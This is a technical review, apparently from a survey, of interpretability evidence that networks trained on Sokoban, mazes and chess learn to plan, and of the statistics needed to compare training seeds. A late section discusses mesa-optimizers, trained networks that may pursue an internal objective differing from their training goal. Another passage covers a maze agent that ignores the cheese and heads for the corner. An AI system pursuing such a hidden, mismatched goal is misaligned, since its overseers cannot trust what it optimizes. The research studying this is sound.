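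The two groups seem to disagree about whether it works better to edit the agent's route or the routes of boxes. In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, edits to the agent's route had success rates of 90% or more, compared with 56% to 81% for edits to box routes. In the FAR.AI network, probe-based edits to box directions changed the agent's move in 49.3% of cases on average, while edits to agent directions rarely did.

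This could be a real difference between two trained networks, but the tests differed too. Bush and colleagues used simple levels they had designed and repeated part of each edit at every step, while FAR.AI's researchers used hard levels and counted single moves. Much of the gap may be explained by the later finding that the agent channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues' walking levels test that situation, whereas many of the moves that FAR.AI's researchers tried to change in ordinary hard levels were probably pushes. Running both kinds of edit on both networks, with the same levels, would show whether any difference remains.

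## Maze, chess and other agents studied in one or a few runs

The Sokoban comparison held the training recipe fixed across five runs. The main studies of maze solvers and chess networks either examined a single network or compared networks that differed in design or training data as well as seed. They can't separate the effect of the seed from other causes, but they show which parts of a planning mechanism to look for in a second run.

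### Two maze transformers, Stan and Terry

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out the path through a maze. The network receives the maze as text that lists the pairs of neighbouring squares with an opening between them. The pairs are in random order, each followed by a semicolon, and the start and target come after the list. The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares.

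The researchers trained many networks with different hyperparameters and picked the most accurate one for each of two types of positional embedding, which tells a transformer where each item is in its input. One network, Stan, learned a separate set of numbers for every position and solved 96.6% of mazes. The other, Terry, used rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart two items are, and solved 94.3%. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters, but Stan has eight attention heads per layer and Terry has four.

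In both networks, first-layer heads attend from each semicolon to the two connected squares listed just before it, such as (4,4) and (4,5), and copy information about them to the semicolon's position. All four of Terry's first-layer heads do this, but only three of Stan's eight do.

If you coloured the maze like a chessboard, every connection would join a light square to a dark one. One of Stan's three heads attends mostly to squares of one colour, and the other two attend mostly to squares of the other. Terry's heads divide the squares less cleanly, and the division varies across the maze.

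Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see how the networks store the connections. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. In Terry, a single feature was nearly always enough to tell whether the maze had a given connection. Stan needed two, one specific to the connection and a general one that accompanied every connection. A second autoencoder trained on Stan found the same two-part code, so the code is probably not an accident of the first autoencoder. But like a new probe seed, the second autoencoder reuses the same trained network, so it doesn't show what another training run would learn.

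Spies and colleagues then switched features on or off and checked whether the network behaved as if the maze had gained or lost a connection. Adding connections worked better than removing them, which they describe as an asymmetry in how transformers use such features. Almost all the evidence for this comes from Terry. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked. But the removal test wasn't a fair one, because it used mazes with one more connection than Stan had seen in training, and Stan failed on those even without any edits.

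### Why the seed can't be singled out

The paper suggests that the type of positional embedding affects how a transformer structures its map of the maze. This is plausible, since Stan may not fully separate a token's content from its position. But the two networks also differ in their number of attention heads, and their random draws differed even if both runs used the same seed number. Any of these differences could explain Stan's two-part code, and comparing one network of each type is not enough to determine which does.

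The cause of Stan's trouble with long lists is much clearer. Spies and colleagues tested all the networks from their search on mazes with more connections than in training, and only those with rotary embeddings had any success. A difference across so many networks is unlikely to be due to chance. The two-part code could be studied the same way, by training several seeds with each combination of embedding and number of heads, then counting how many networks in each group need two features per connection.

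Neither network provides direct evidence of planning. The edits show that the networks store a map of the available steps and use it when they write the path, but a plan would be a sequence of chosen steps. Stan and Terry store the map differently but might still find the route in the same way.

### A maze agent that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, numbered 1 to 15. During training, network *n* always found the cheese somewhere in the top-right *n* × *n* squares. Mini and colleagues concentrated on network 5, partly because it was known to sometimes ignore cheese placed elsewhere in the maze and head for the top-right corner.

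The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Three distances were enough to predict, with 82.4% accuracy, whether it would reach the cheese. It was less likely to do so when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps away, or far away in a straight line. The many seeds mentioned in the paper are evaluation seeds used to generate mazes, not training seeds.

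The effect of straight-line distance is odd for a planner, because when walls are in the way, the time a route takes depends on the number of steps. The effect looks more like a reaction to seeing cheese nearby. It is weak evidence, though, since leaving this distance out only lowered prediction accuracy to 81.7%.

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. In 11 of them, activity was high at the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. At the point where the routes split, the network's preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

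They could also redirect the agent by raising one activation out of 32,768, at the position where they wanted it to go. This often worked, but less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels was slightly more effective than editing one, and moving the actual cheese was more effective still, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's location.

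These channels represent a destination, but Mini and colleagues did not test whether the network also forms a route to it before moving. Later layers might work out a path to the destination or rely on learned reactions. A goal that researchers can edit is a useful part of a planning mechanism, but does not by itself meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning.

For 12 of the other networks, Mini and colleagues analysed only behaviour, using about 550 mazes each. They left out networks 1 and 2, which never went after cheese outside the top-right region. In all 13 networks, including network 5, the agent was less likely to go for cheese that was many steps away or far from the corner. Straight-line distance from the point where the routes split had the same effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

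Each network had trained with the cheese in a different region, and there was only one network per region, so the differences in this last result may come from the training region rather than the seed. The estimates are also rough. For network 5, the coefficient for straight-line distance was −0.52 in the large sample of mazes and −0.75 in the small one. The regressions also don't show whether the other networks have channels that track the cheese.

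### Look-ahead in one chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, so it chooses a move in a single pass. The study used one network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, the strongest that the Leela project officially supported when the work began.

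Jenner and colleagues wanted chess puzzles that simple rules of thumb are unlikely to solve. From 900,000 puzzles they discarded those that a smaller Leela network could solve and those that the network they studied got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and delivers checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

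The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so Jenner and colleagues could test what it stores at each one. They made a small change to a position that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the activations at one square into its run on the original board. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Leaving out squares where one would expect an effect anyway, the most influential other square in each puzzle cut the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

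One attention head, L12H12, carries information from the landing square of the follow-up move to the landing square of the first move. Setting just one of its attention weights to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Another group of heads attends along the lines on which a particular piece can move. Stopping these heads from reading the follow-up move's landing square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. This is the closest the study comes to evidence that the network predicts consequences, because it suggests that the network works out what the rook would attack from h4.

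A probe trained on a Leela network predicted the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The error bars show variation across five trainings of the probe on the same Leela network.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Their choice of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles, so the results are strong evidence of look-ahead in positions with that kind of reply.

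Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, searched the same network for information about moves further ahead, and found it for the fifth move and, more faintly, the seventh, counting both players' moves. Cruz also tested the network on 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines of play. Disrupting the landing square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line. This is what we would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other. Cruz acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could also explain the results, so the experiments show at least a planning-like mechanism.

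Head L12H12 was most important in sacrifices, especially those leading to checkmate, while a different head did more in longer puzzles without checkmate. Two networks could therefore appear to use different mechanisms only because researchers tested them on different kinds of puzzle. Anyone repeating the tests on another training run also can't rely on the labels to match heads, since a different head could do the job of L12H12 in that run.

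### Tests on other Leela networks

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the same Leela network would choose after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the last. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on them. The results were much the same as in solved puzzles. The landing square of the follow-up move had an unusually large effect, L12H12 carried information back from it, and a probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

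The network had evidently looked ahead but then played a different move, usually a quiet one instead of a check or capture. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play in the late layers. Pushing the activations away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The search that supplies the network's training targets put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move in these positions, so the training objective is not at fault.

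Puzzle scores alone may not show which seeds produced a network that looks ahead. Suppose two runs both learn look-ahead, but the late layers of one override it more often. That run would solve fewer puzzles, and a researcher who looked only at the scores might conclude that it had not learned to look ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues also examined four more Leela networks from several generations of training, with 10 or 15 layers and widths from 256 to 768. All four found correct solutions in earlier layers and then lost some of them. They did not repeat the look-ahead tests on these networks, so the evidence for look-ahead in all three papers comes from a single training run and a lightly retrained copy of it. Results from the other four would be weak evidence about the effect of the seed anyway, because the networks differ in too many other ways.

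A proper comparison of seeds looks feasible for this network. It learned from an earlier network's games rather than its own, so one could train it again on the same games with new initial weights.

### Other agents in the Sokoban study

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in agents other than their DRC(3,3). These include a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and a single tick before each move, and a DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks. They also include a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, playing Sokoban, and a DRC playing Mini PacMan, a small grid version of the arcade game.

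Their designs alone should make these agents plan differently. A DRC(1,9) applies the same weights nine times in a row, so one set of kernels can keep extending a path. A DRC(9,1) has different weights in each layer, so it can extend a path by nine squares before its first move only if several layers have each learned to extend paths. An ordinary ResNet has no memory between moves, so it would have to rebuild its plan from the board each time. Mini PacMan has no boxes, so a network can't store plans as the directions of future pushes, and a probe for those directions would have nothing to detect.

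These differences would exist whatever the seed. Measuring the seed's effect would require several runs of each design, so that variation within a design could be compared with differences between designs. The extra agents instead help show whether planning depends on the particular combination of a DRC(3,3) and Sokoban. It seems not to, but each test kept part of that combination. The ResNet still played Sokoban, and the agent in Mini PacMan was still a DRC. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

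### What varied in each study

None of these comparisons looks inside two networks that differ only in their training seed:

| Study | Networks examined | How researchers chose them | What differed besides chance | Evidence related to planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and colleagues | Two | Most accurate for each positional embedding | Positional embedding, number of heads | Editable map of connections |
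| Mini and colleagues | One internally, 12 more by behaviour | Known to pursue the wrong goal | Where the cheese was during training | Editable location of the goal |
| Jenner and colleagues | One | Strongest supported Leela network at the time | Nothing to compare | Stored follow-up moves that affect the choice of move |
| Cruz | The same one | To extend the earlier study | Nothing to compare | Moves further ahead, alternative lines |
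| Sandmann and colleagues | The same one for look-ahead, four more for lost solutions | To extend the earlier study, and to cover a range of sizes | Width, depth, training generation | Look-ahead even when the final move is wrong |
| Bush and colleagues, additional agents | DRCs with fewer or more ticks, a ResNet, a Mini PacMan agent | To test other designs and another game | Architecture or game | Signs of planning in each |

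The last column depends on what the researchers looked for. Spies and colleagues did not probe Stan or Terry for future steps of the path, and Mini and colleagues did not look for a stored route. The maze networks in both studies might pass these tests. The apparent difference between a chess network that looks ahead and a maze network that stores a goal may therefore come from the experiments, and finding out would require running the same tests on both.

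## Telling differences between runs from noise in the measurement

Suppose a researcher fits a probe to each of two maze networks that differ only in their training seed, and the probes score 90 and 84. With one measurement per network, the researcher can't tell whether the gap comes from a difference between the networks, a second probe that trained less well, or a harder second set of test mazes.

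### More probes or more networks

Think of each score as the average for the training recipe, plus an amount by which this network differs from that average, plus an amount by which this probe differs from other probes on the same network. If the researcher trains *R* networks and fits *k* probes to each, and all these differences are independent, the variance of the overall average is

*σ*²<sub>training</sub>/*R* + *σ*²<sub>probe</sub>/(*Rk*).

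The first term doesn't contain *k*. Whatever is unusual about a network affects all of its probes, so averaging over them can't cancel it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose scores vary between networks with a standard deviation of 6 points (a variance of 36), and between probes on one network with a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4):

| Networks | Probes per network | Variance of the average | Standard deviation |
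|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 36 + 0.8 = 36.8 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 36 + 0.04 = 36.04 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.2 + 0.8 = 8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.2 + 0.16 = 7.36 | 2.7 |

Increasing the number of probes on one network from five to a hundred barely reduces the uncertainty. Fitting one probe to each of five networks takes no more probes than the first row but more than halves the uncertainty.

A researcher with one network would not notice the problem, because the five probe scores would differ by only about 2 points and their average would look accurate to within about 0.9 points (2/√5). But as an estimate for the training recipe, that average is uncertain by about 6 points.

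A second probe on each network is still useful because it shows how much of the variation comes from the probes. With five probes per network, the variance between the networks' averages should be about 36.8, and the researcher can subtract the 0.8 that comes from the probes. With only one probe per network, the variance should be about 40, and the researcher couldn't tell how much of it to subtract.

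The choice of test levels adds another error. If every network is tested on the same levels, an unusually hard set lowers all the scores. Testing on more levels reduces this error, but adding networks or probes does not. The error largely cancels when the researcher compares networks, unless some levels suit one network better than another.

### What five probes on one agent measure

Bush and colleagues fitted five probes to one Sokoban agent, so *R* is 1 and *k* is 5 in the formula. Their error bars therefore don't measure variation between training runs.

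Small error bars are to be expected here. The probes use logistic regression, which has essentially one best solution for a given dataset, so they should end up close together whatever their initial weights. When Bush and colleagues edited the third layer to send the agent along a longer walking route, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.0 across the five probes, so it clearly didn't depend on the probe's initial weights. But this is no evidence of how well the same edits would work on a second agent, where they might succeed 98% of the time or 40%.

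The error bars also leave out some of the uncertainty about this one agent. The probes were all trained on the same 3,000 episodes, so the spread between them doesn't include the variation that would come from collecting new episodes. The 200 test levels of each kind came from 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. If the agent handles all versions of a design alike, the test amounts to something closer to 25 independent levels than 200.

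The spread is more informative for the random probes used for comparison. Each random probe keeps its random direction, so five probes make five quite different edits. In the walking levels, their wide spread makes the average success rate at each layer uncertain by about 15 to 17 points, which is still far less than the gap between random and trained probes.

### How much a test can vary

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action. Cheung and He used each model to choose actions with the cross-entropy method, an explicit planning procedure that tries out many action sequences in the model, keeps the best and samples more like them.

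In a simulated task that involved moving objects in three dimensions, an unmodified model reached between 58% and 84% of its goals across three evaluation seeds, a standard deviation of 13.1 points. Each evaluation had 50 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 70% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 6.5 points, so luck on individual attempts may explain only part of the spread, though three results are too few to be sure. On two other tasks, success rates ranged from 84% to 96% and from 82% to 88%. By comparison, the largest improvement from any change Cheung and He made to the models was 4.9 points.

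Each change was evaluated on the same seeds before and after, and comparing the matching pairs reduced the measurement noise. A single pair was still unreliable. For one training run on the object-moving task, the three paired differences were +6, −4 and +6.

Repeating a measurement doesn't remove an error that every repetition shares. Cheung and He used a decoder, a kind of probe, to read physical positions from the models' predictions. To find out how much of the error came from the predictions, they also applied the decoder to the models' representations of what actually happened next. On the object-moving task, the error in this second reading was almost as large as in the first, so the predictions accounted for only 0.3% of the first reading's error.

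Differences between test sets can also be mistaken for differences between training runs. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) trained a network with three seeds to predict the next state of a puzzle described in text. Each seed also determined which puzzles were held out for testing, and two of the seeds selected the same ones. Those two runs differed by 1.5 points, while the third, tested on different puzzles, differed by 11.0. Simple methods with no randomness in training scored exactly the same with the two matching seeds, which confirms that the test hadn't changed.

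One pair of runs gives only a rough idea of training noise. Still, the spread across these three results came mostly from the puzzles, and treating them as three training runs on one test would have wrongly attributed it to training.

In both systems, an explicit procedure outside the network does the planning. The results are therefore evidence about measurement, but not about whether networks learn to plan by themselves.

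Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured both kinds of variation on a robot arm that learned to put a ball in a basket by imitating a person. This isn't a study of planning either, but Cowling tested several training seeds and retested some of the trained networks. Two tests of the same network, with ten attempts each, differed by two successes on average. For one learning method with 200 demonstrations, one seed scored 3 out of 10 and another scored 7. When Cowling retested the second seed six days later, it scored only 2, which would have reversed the ranking of the two seeds.

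A more specific measurement can help tell differences between runs from noise. With another method, four seeds scored 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of 10, which could just about be luck. Cowling also recorded whether the arm moved at all. It failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of the attempts, which is very unlikely to be luck. For planners, a difference in how often a plan reaches the target may likewise be easier to detect than a difference in how many levels the networks solve.

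### When two explanations fit one network

Even with accurate measurements, a researcher can report a difference between runs that doesn't exist, because several explanations can fit the same network. Sometimes the explanation changes with the data or settings the researcher uses. Other times, more than one explanation would fit even with unlimited data, a problem called *non-identifiability*.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the first problem in language models. They looked for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce a particular behaviour, and repeated the search 100 times on resampled versions of the same data. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have 26 between them, so their overlap is 14/26, or 0.54.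 The average overlap across all models and tasks was 0.56. With different search settings, the overlap with a typical circuit could fall below 0.1.

Suppose someone extracts one circuit from each of two training runs, matches their components, and finds an overlap of 0.5. This is evidence of different mechanisms only if repeated searches within each network produce circuits that overlap much more.

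Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed between rare and common words, and also between repeated searches with words of the same frequency. But connections found only with one kind of word also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

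The harder problem is non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how two explanations can fit the same activations. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and each has an activation of 0.1 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. Either unit computes OR if we count activations above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we count only those above 0.7. XOR is on when OR is on and AND is off, so we could explain it by saying that the first unit computes OR and the second AND, or the reverse. Both explanations match every activation.

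The two descriptions predict different outputs if we intervene by raising the first unit from 0.5 to 0.9 while one input is on. If that unit computes OR, it was already on, so the output should stay on, but if it computes AND, the increase turns it on, so the output should switch off.

Interventions don't always single out one algorithm, though. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on a real XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, and both passed every intervention test. Counting both algorithms, there were 159 ways to match one to the network's units. The same network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

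It is unclear how far this applies to planners. XOR has only four inputs, while a Sokoban agent has to handle a huge number of levels, which should rule out many accidental matches. Networks that had to compute several functions at once did have fewer valid explanations. But larger networks had more valid explanations, and a DRC is far larger than any of these networks.

An explanation that makes good predictions may be enough for controlling a single network, even if other explanations fit equally well, but it isn't enough for comparing two networks. Suppose researchers explain one training run with A and another with B. If both explanations fit both networks, the reported difference reflects only which explanation the researchers tried first. They should test A and B on both networks. If A passes in the first and fails in the second, that is evidence of a real difference.

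Some differences between seeds are real. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether they had read an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. For each network, they found the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. A set qualified if replacing its activations with those from another input changed the output to match that input's in over 90% of cases. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Sampling noise can't explain these differences because they tested every possible case.

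The networks may still use the same algorithm but store its result in more or fewer units. The count also depends on the cut-off. Five language models that differed only in their seed all needed two attention heads to reach a 90% cut-off, but at 95% some needed two and others three. If the best pair of heads scores 95.1% in one network and 94.9% in another, the reported counts differ by a whole head although the scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

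### A design that separates the sources

Suppose a team understands one Sokoban network well and trains ten more with the same recipe but new seeds. The team wants to know whether all ten plan the same way.

The team could measure each network more than once by fitting three probes to it, with different probe seeds and episodes, and testing it on two sets of levels, the same two for every network. This keeps the team from mistaking a poor probe or an unlucky set of levels for an effect of training. The extra probes are for measuring the noise, since with the invented variances from earlier, using three per network instead of one would reduce the uncertainty of the average only from 2.0 points to 1.9. The team should also use separate seeds for training, probing and testing, so that a new training seed doesn't change the test as well.

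The team can use the network it already understands to choose the layer to probe, the size of the edits and the passing score. It should write these down before looking inside the new networks. Otherwise it could keep adjusting the test until each network passed, and the seeds would agree partly because of the adjustments. The final count should exclude the first network because the team chose the criteria to suit it.

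He and colleagues showed that this is practical. Before running their final tests on seven language models, they registered their claims about circuits and predicted how many interventions each would need. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims, and for 89% of those 220, the number of interventions needed was within the predicted range.

They also found that a common way of checking such claims makes many mistakes close to the cut-off. With 100 prompts per candidate circuit, it accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, it still accepted 16%. The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of a network's distance from the cut-off, so halving that distance requires about four times as many. The team should therefore publish each network's score as well as whether it passed.

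The team needs to repeat the ablations and edits in all ten networks, since probe scores alone don't show what affects behaviour. It can't reuse channel numbers from the first network, so it has to find the relevant channels in each network by what they do. It should find them on one set of levels and run the tests on another, so that channels that matched by luck don't inflate the result. Activations may also be larger in some networks than in others, so an edit of fixed size could fail in one network only because it was too weak. The team should therefore scale edits to each network's usual activations.

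If an automatic rule picks the wrong channels, an edit can fail even though the network has the mechanism. Someone could check for this by labelling the channels by hand in two or three networks, without knowing how those networks did in the causal tests. Even simple judgements need checking. When Cowling compared the scores for 1,340 robot attempts with the recordings, 16 attempts scored as successes were failures and 6 scored as failures were successes.

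Some results come from the architecture or the probe rather than training. To detect these, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

In Sokoban, the probes predict the agent's own future moves, but an untrained agent moves almost at random. To give both networks the same labels, the team could show the untrained network the boards from a trained agent's games and train the probe to predict the trained agent's moves.

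**The team needs a control network that plays well without planning.** An untrained network can't play, so testing one can't show whether the test detects planning or just competence. The control could perhaps be trained on levels simple enough to solve with stored reactions. If it also passes, the test isn't specific to planning. The control should have the same amount of training as the other networks. Cheung and He added a training objective that seemed to cut prediction error by more than 90% on one task, but the same amount of ordinary training did just as well.

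The team also has to establish that the control doesn't plan before using it to judge the tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues faced a similar problem in showing that their method could detect two mechanisms. They trained six small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules depended on different components. They then ran their method, and it detected the difference. A Sokoban team could first block familiar routes and check that the control keeps making its usual moves.

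If one of the ten networks then fails a causal test that the other nine pass, and keeps failing with new probes and new levels, it most likely works differently from the others. To find out how, the team would have to propose another mechanism, find an intervention that would lead to different moves under the two mechanisms, and try it on all ten networks.

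## What a claim based on one training run can establish

A researcher who finds planning in one trained network might conclude that this network plans, that networks of its kind can plan, or that networks trained the same way usually plan. "DRC agents plan" could mean any of these, but each claim needs different evidence.

A researcher needs to train only one network to show that it plans, because the claim is about that network alone. There is strong evidence that Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent forms plans and acts on them, and weaker evidence that it evaluates them.

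Other people can check such a claim by analysing the same network again. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained box-pushing network and asked whether it formed internal plans, without showing them the Bush paper's findings. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did best on the probing results and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with three seeds, but the seeds applied to the AI agents and not to the network's training, so the experiment provides no evidence about other training runs. The check was also not fully independent, because Chung co-wrote the Bush paper and the language models may have learned of its findings during their own training.

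### "Can learn to plan"

The abstract of the Bush paper claims that model-free agents, which have no explicit model of their environment, "can learn to plan". One model-free agent that learned to plan is enough to establish this. The agent in the paper is clearly model-free, because the term describes how an agent was built and trained, not what it learned. The term would still apply if the agent had learned part of a model of how boxes move, as Taufeeque and colleagues later found in a similar network. The general claim is therefore as well supported as the claim that this agent plans, and more training runs would add little to it.

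Neuroscientists face the same issue because they often study only one or two animals. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, argue that a single animal is enough to prove that an effect exists. In their example, one talking dog would be enough to show that a dog can talk.

"Can" could also be meant in a stronger sense, that any model-free agent would learn to plan with suitable training. One DRC does not show this, because its memory has the same shape as the board, which probably makes planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues leave this question open.

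They don't claim that DRCs usually learn to plan, and one run could not have shown it.

### Do mesa-optimizers exist?

Taufeeque and colleagues make a bolder existence claim. They write that their work settles whether "agentic mesa-optimizers exist", and that the answer is yes.

A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained network that searches internally for the options that score best on an objective it represents explicitly. This objective may differ from the one used in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which introduced the term, describes an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for either doors or red things, and would do equally well in training either way.

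The word "agentic" excludes cases such as transformers that fit a line to the examples in their input, which other researchers had called mesa-optimizers. An agent that pushes boxes towards targets over many steps clearly qualifies. The rest of the argument has three premises:

- Training produced the network's planning procedure.
- The network searches among possible plans.
- It chooses between plans using an objective that it represents explicitly.

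Nobody programmed the procedure, so training must have produced it. The network also extends several routes and drops the blocked ones, which is at least a limited kind of search. The objective is harder to establish.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in the path channels to a Q-function, which estimates how good an action would be in a given situation. But the activity doesn't measure the reward used in training. Training penalized every step, so a long route should score lower than a short one, yet the path channels don't represent this penalty. The network usually takes short routes only because it completes them sooner.

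Taufeeque and colleagues treat the missing step cost as a harmless difference between the network's objective and its training reward. A critic could reply that the network has no explicit objective, only a process that tends to produce good routes. The critic is right about route length, which nothing in the path channels represents, but the channels' activity does reflect whether a route leads to a target and whether an obstacle blocks it. The claim that the network has an explicit objective is reasonable if representing those two properties is enough, but unproven if the network must calculate a score for each complete plan.

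Training more seeds can't settle this, because the critic would make the same objection to fifty more networks with the same path channels. A better test would be to change the objective in one network without changing the search. For example, a researcher could write the activity that normally marks a target onto an empty square. If the network then planned a route for a box to that square, this would be evidence that it represents its goal separately from the procedure that finds routes. Researchers would still have to specify how much of an objective a network must represent to count as a *mesa-optimizer*.

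If all three premises hold for the original network, then agentic mesa-optimizers exist, even if no other seed ever produces one.

### How much a row of successes shows about the recipe

The strength of the evidence for a claim about what usually happens depends on the number of runs. If a share *r* of the runs under one training recipe learn to plan, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs all plan is *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *r* were 30%, four runs would all plan less than 1% of the time, so four successes in four runs are good evidence that *r* is higher than 30%.

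By convention, researchers reject any rate that would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate they can't reject is the solution to *r*<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which is

*r* = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the acquisition rate. It assumes that only planners pass the test. If the test also passes some networks that don't plan, the bound is lower:

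| Runs, all successful | Lower bound if only planners pass | Lower bound if 20% of non-planners also pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 47% | 34% |
| 5 | 55% | 44% |
| 11 | 76% | 70% |
| 59 | 95% | 94% |

The last column replaces *r* in the formula with *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), the chance that a run passes. Fries and Maris make the same correction for tests with a 5% false-positive rate and get a lower bound of 18% for two animals and 34% for three. They suggest a bound below 50% is too low to be useful, so they recommend at least five animals for a claim about what is typical.

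If a single training run produces a network that plans, that excludes only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be much higher, but one run is not enough to distinguish a recipe that nearly always produces planners from one that does so a quarter of the time.

### Why the original Sokoban network doesn't count

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels by examining one network, then looked for them in four others and found them in each. Only the four later networks count as tests, because the researchers described path channels based on what they saw in the first. If they had started with a network that stored its plans differently, they would have described that mechanism instead and looked for it in the other runs.

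The original network would have matched the description whatever the acquisition rate was, so the comparison provides only four new tests. If all four new networks have path channels and kernels that extend paths, the lower bound on the acquisition rate for this combination is 47%, not the 55% obtained by also counting the original network.

Taufeeque and colleagues write that "most networks" have the winner-takes-all mechanism. If this means that one of the new runs lacked it, three successes in four lower the bound further, to 25%. They reported no test of the pruning of blocked routes in the new runs, so their results give no bound for it.

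The same network can be a test of one hypothesis but not of another. Bush and colleagues chose the two concepts to probe for by thinking about Sokoban, so their agent could have failed to represent them. The agent was a fair first test of the hypothesis that it would represent those concepts, but not of the details they noticed only after looking inside it.

### Mixed results

When some runs succeed and others fail, researchers can calculate an exact interval for the success rate from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes. A 95% interval excludes a rate as too low if it would produce at least the observed number of successes less than 2.5% of the time, and as too high if it would produce at most that number less than 2.5% of the time.

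In one of Frydenlund's path-star settings with three arms, 4 of 11 runs succeeded, which gives an exact 95% interval of 10.9% to 69.2% for the success rate. In a later experiment by Frydenlund with interleaved arms, 3 of 5 runs succeeded, for an interval of 14.7% to 94.7%. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result shows whether the training recipe usually works.

Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, recommend a Bayesian version of this calculation and note that it applies directly to neural networks. With their method, 4 successes in 5 runs (80%), 10 in 20 (50%) and 22 in 50 (44%) all give a lower bound of about 25%. They add that the method does not work for a single participant.

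### What a small sample misses

Suppose that one run in five produces a different planning mechanism from the rest. The chance that five runs contain no example of it is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. A researcher who saw five similar networks might report that the recipe always produces the same mechanism, although a fifth of future runs would be exceptions. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception, the researcher would need 14 runs. Even 59 runs with the same mechanism can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a different mechanism that appears in one run in twenty-five.

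In 30 small networks, He and colleagues counted the hidden units that carried the answer, and only one network needed four. A random sample of five of these networks would leave out that one 83% of the time.

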